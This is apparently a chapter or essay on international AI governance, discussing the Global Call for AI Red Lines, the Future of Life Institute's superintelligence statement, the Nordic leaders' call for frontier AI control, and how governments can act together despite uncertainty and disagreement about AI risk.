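Some campaigners think governments should not wait for a common understanding. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI can still agree on "what AI must never do", according to *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. The ozone negotiators, for example, signed their treaty before anyone had proved that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole.

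Governments that disagree about AI's risks can most easily act together on precautions that make sense under several different expectations. Suppose an AI accident would cost each of two governments $100 billion. The first thinks the chance of it is 4%, and the second thinks it is 40%. A rule on reporting incidents would cost each $1 billion and halve the risk. It is worth $2 billion to the first government and $20 billion to the second, so both should want it. Delaying frontier AI for a year would cost each $15 billion and, in this example, remove the risk entirely. That is worth $40 billion to the second government but only $4 billion to the first. The two can act together without agreeing on the risk, but only on measures that the less worried government thinks are worth the cost.

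Uncertainty can be a reason to act. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues showed in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) that greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage, provided that each extra degree does more harm than the last. If damage is the square of the temperature rise, for example, a rise known to be 3 degrees does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees does 10 on average (the mean of 4 and 16). The harm from AI may or may not grow this way. If it does, uncertainty gives the world as a whole a stronger reason to be careful, even as it weakens each country's reason to contribute, as it did for the students in Magdeburg.

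### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to put Segerie's idea into practice. Launched on September 22, 2025, it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The signatories now include Pachocki, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and the co-chairs of the UN Panel, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa.

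The signatories had different reasons for signing. Stuart Russell feared that highly capable AI could be the last event in human history, while Ressa listed "epistemic chaos" and violations of human rights among the dangers. The text also mentions engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children.

The organizers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, but they have not endorsed any particular line. The examples on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, differ greatly in how much governments would have to give up. A government gives up almost nothing by keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but some governments would give up a great deal if they complied with a ban on AI for mass surveillance.

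The organizers also report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is mildly encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favor them already. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons, one of the six, for thirteen years without agreeing on a red line.

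By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The nearest thing was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Norway and Finland published on September 21 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore" an international institution that could verify standards and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds.

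The text specifies no threshold and forbids nothing, and neither the United States nor China was on the list. Most of the signatories' countries have no frontier AI company to restrain, so, somewhat like the students, they were offering to give up little. Their support could still matter if it led to a testing system that the two leading powers later joined. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to seek safeguards against loss of control, but says that both powers would need to take part.

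Three days after the leaders' call, a group of civil society organizations asked governments to go further. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged them to limit AI that improves itself, using a common threshold that independent experts would verify. It pointed out that companies currently set their own limits and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them.

### A ban until scientists agree

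The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the total later passed 134,000.

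Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and it is hard to think of another document they would both sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes some of the signatories' reasons. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that want AI to "groom our kids" and sell advertising. Bengio wanted scientists to find out how to build AI that cannot harm people, and the public to have more say. The signatories supported the same prohibition for different reasons, which makes it an incompletely theorized agreement with remarkably broad support.

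The signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. The institute called it a prohibition, but Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell would presumably let development continue if scientists solved the safety problem, but someone who considers superintelligence immoral would still oppose it.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported unregulated development, but the other 95% must include people who would be happy with ordinary regulation or who had no opinion.

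No country with a frontier AI industry has adopted such a ban. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group quoted by Roussel and colleagues, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. This is a good argument against an American ban that China ignores, but it is much weaker if both countries join the ban and can check each other's compliance.

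### Who has to wait?

The statement on superintelligence makes consensus a condition for building it, while opponents of regulation often make consensus a condition for restricting AI. As long as experts disagree, whichever side has to prove its case first will lose, so a dispute about consensus is often about who has to wait. Neither this statement nor the one from the 2015 summit on gene editing specifies whose agreement would count. The forecasters of 2022 and 2023 changed their minds so little that either side could wait a very long time.

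A government can exploit this. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that people often use uncertainty as an argument against cutting emissions, although their own analysis suggests it is a reason to cut them. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, a sincere request for more work can look just like a delaying tactic. A fairly good test is whether the government can say what finding would change its policy, help to pay for the research and accept a deadline. A government that wants delay will probably ask a new question once the first is answered.

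The strongest argument for reaching a common understanding before acting is that rules without shared facts tend not to last. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, warns that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". Without a common way to measure, nobody can tell who is ignoring the limits. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. But they named no outside body that had verified the pause, so a rival has little reason to count it as restraint.

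Rules made before the facts are known can still last if somebody revises them, as the NIH did with the Asilomar rules on splicing genes. Fauchet expects any AI standard to need revision within a year or two. An early agreement on AI could therefore include a review date and a plan for collecting the evidence. For example, AI companies could give outside evaluators one secret set of test questions for all their models before arguing about where the limit should be.

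Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. A crisis could worry every government at once, which would change their incentives faster than any report could. But governments would have to rely on whatever tests, contacts and draft rules already existed. If a crisis came next year, they would have no agreed way to check whether a company that promised to stop had done so.
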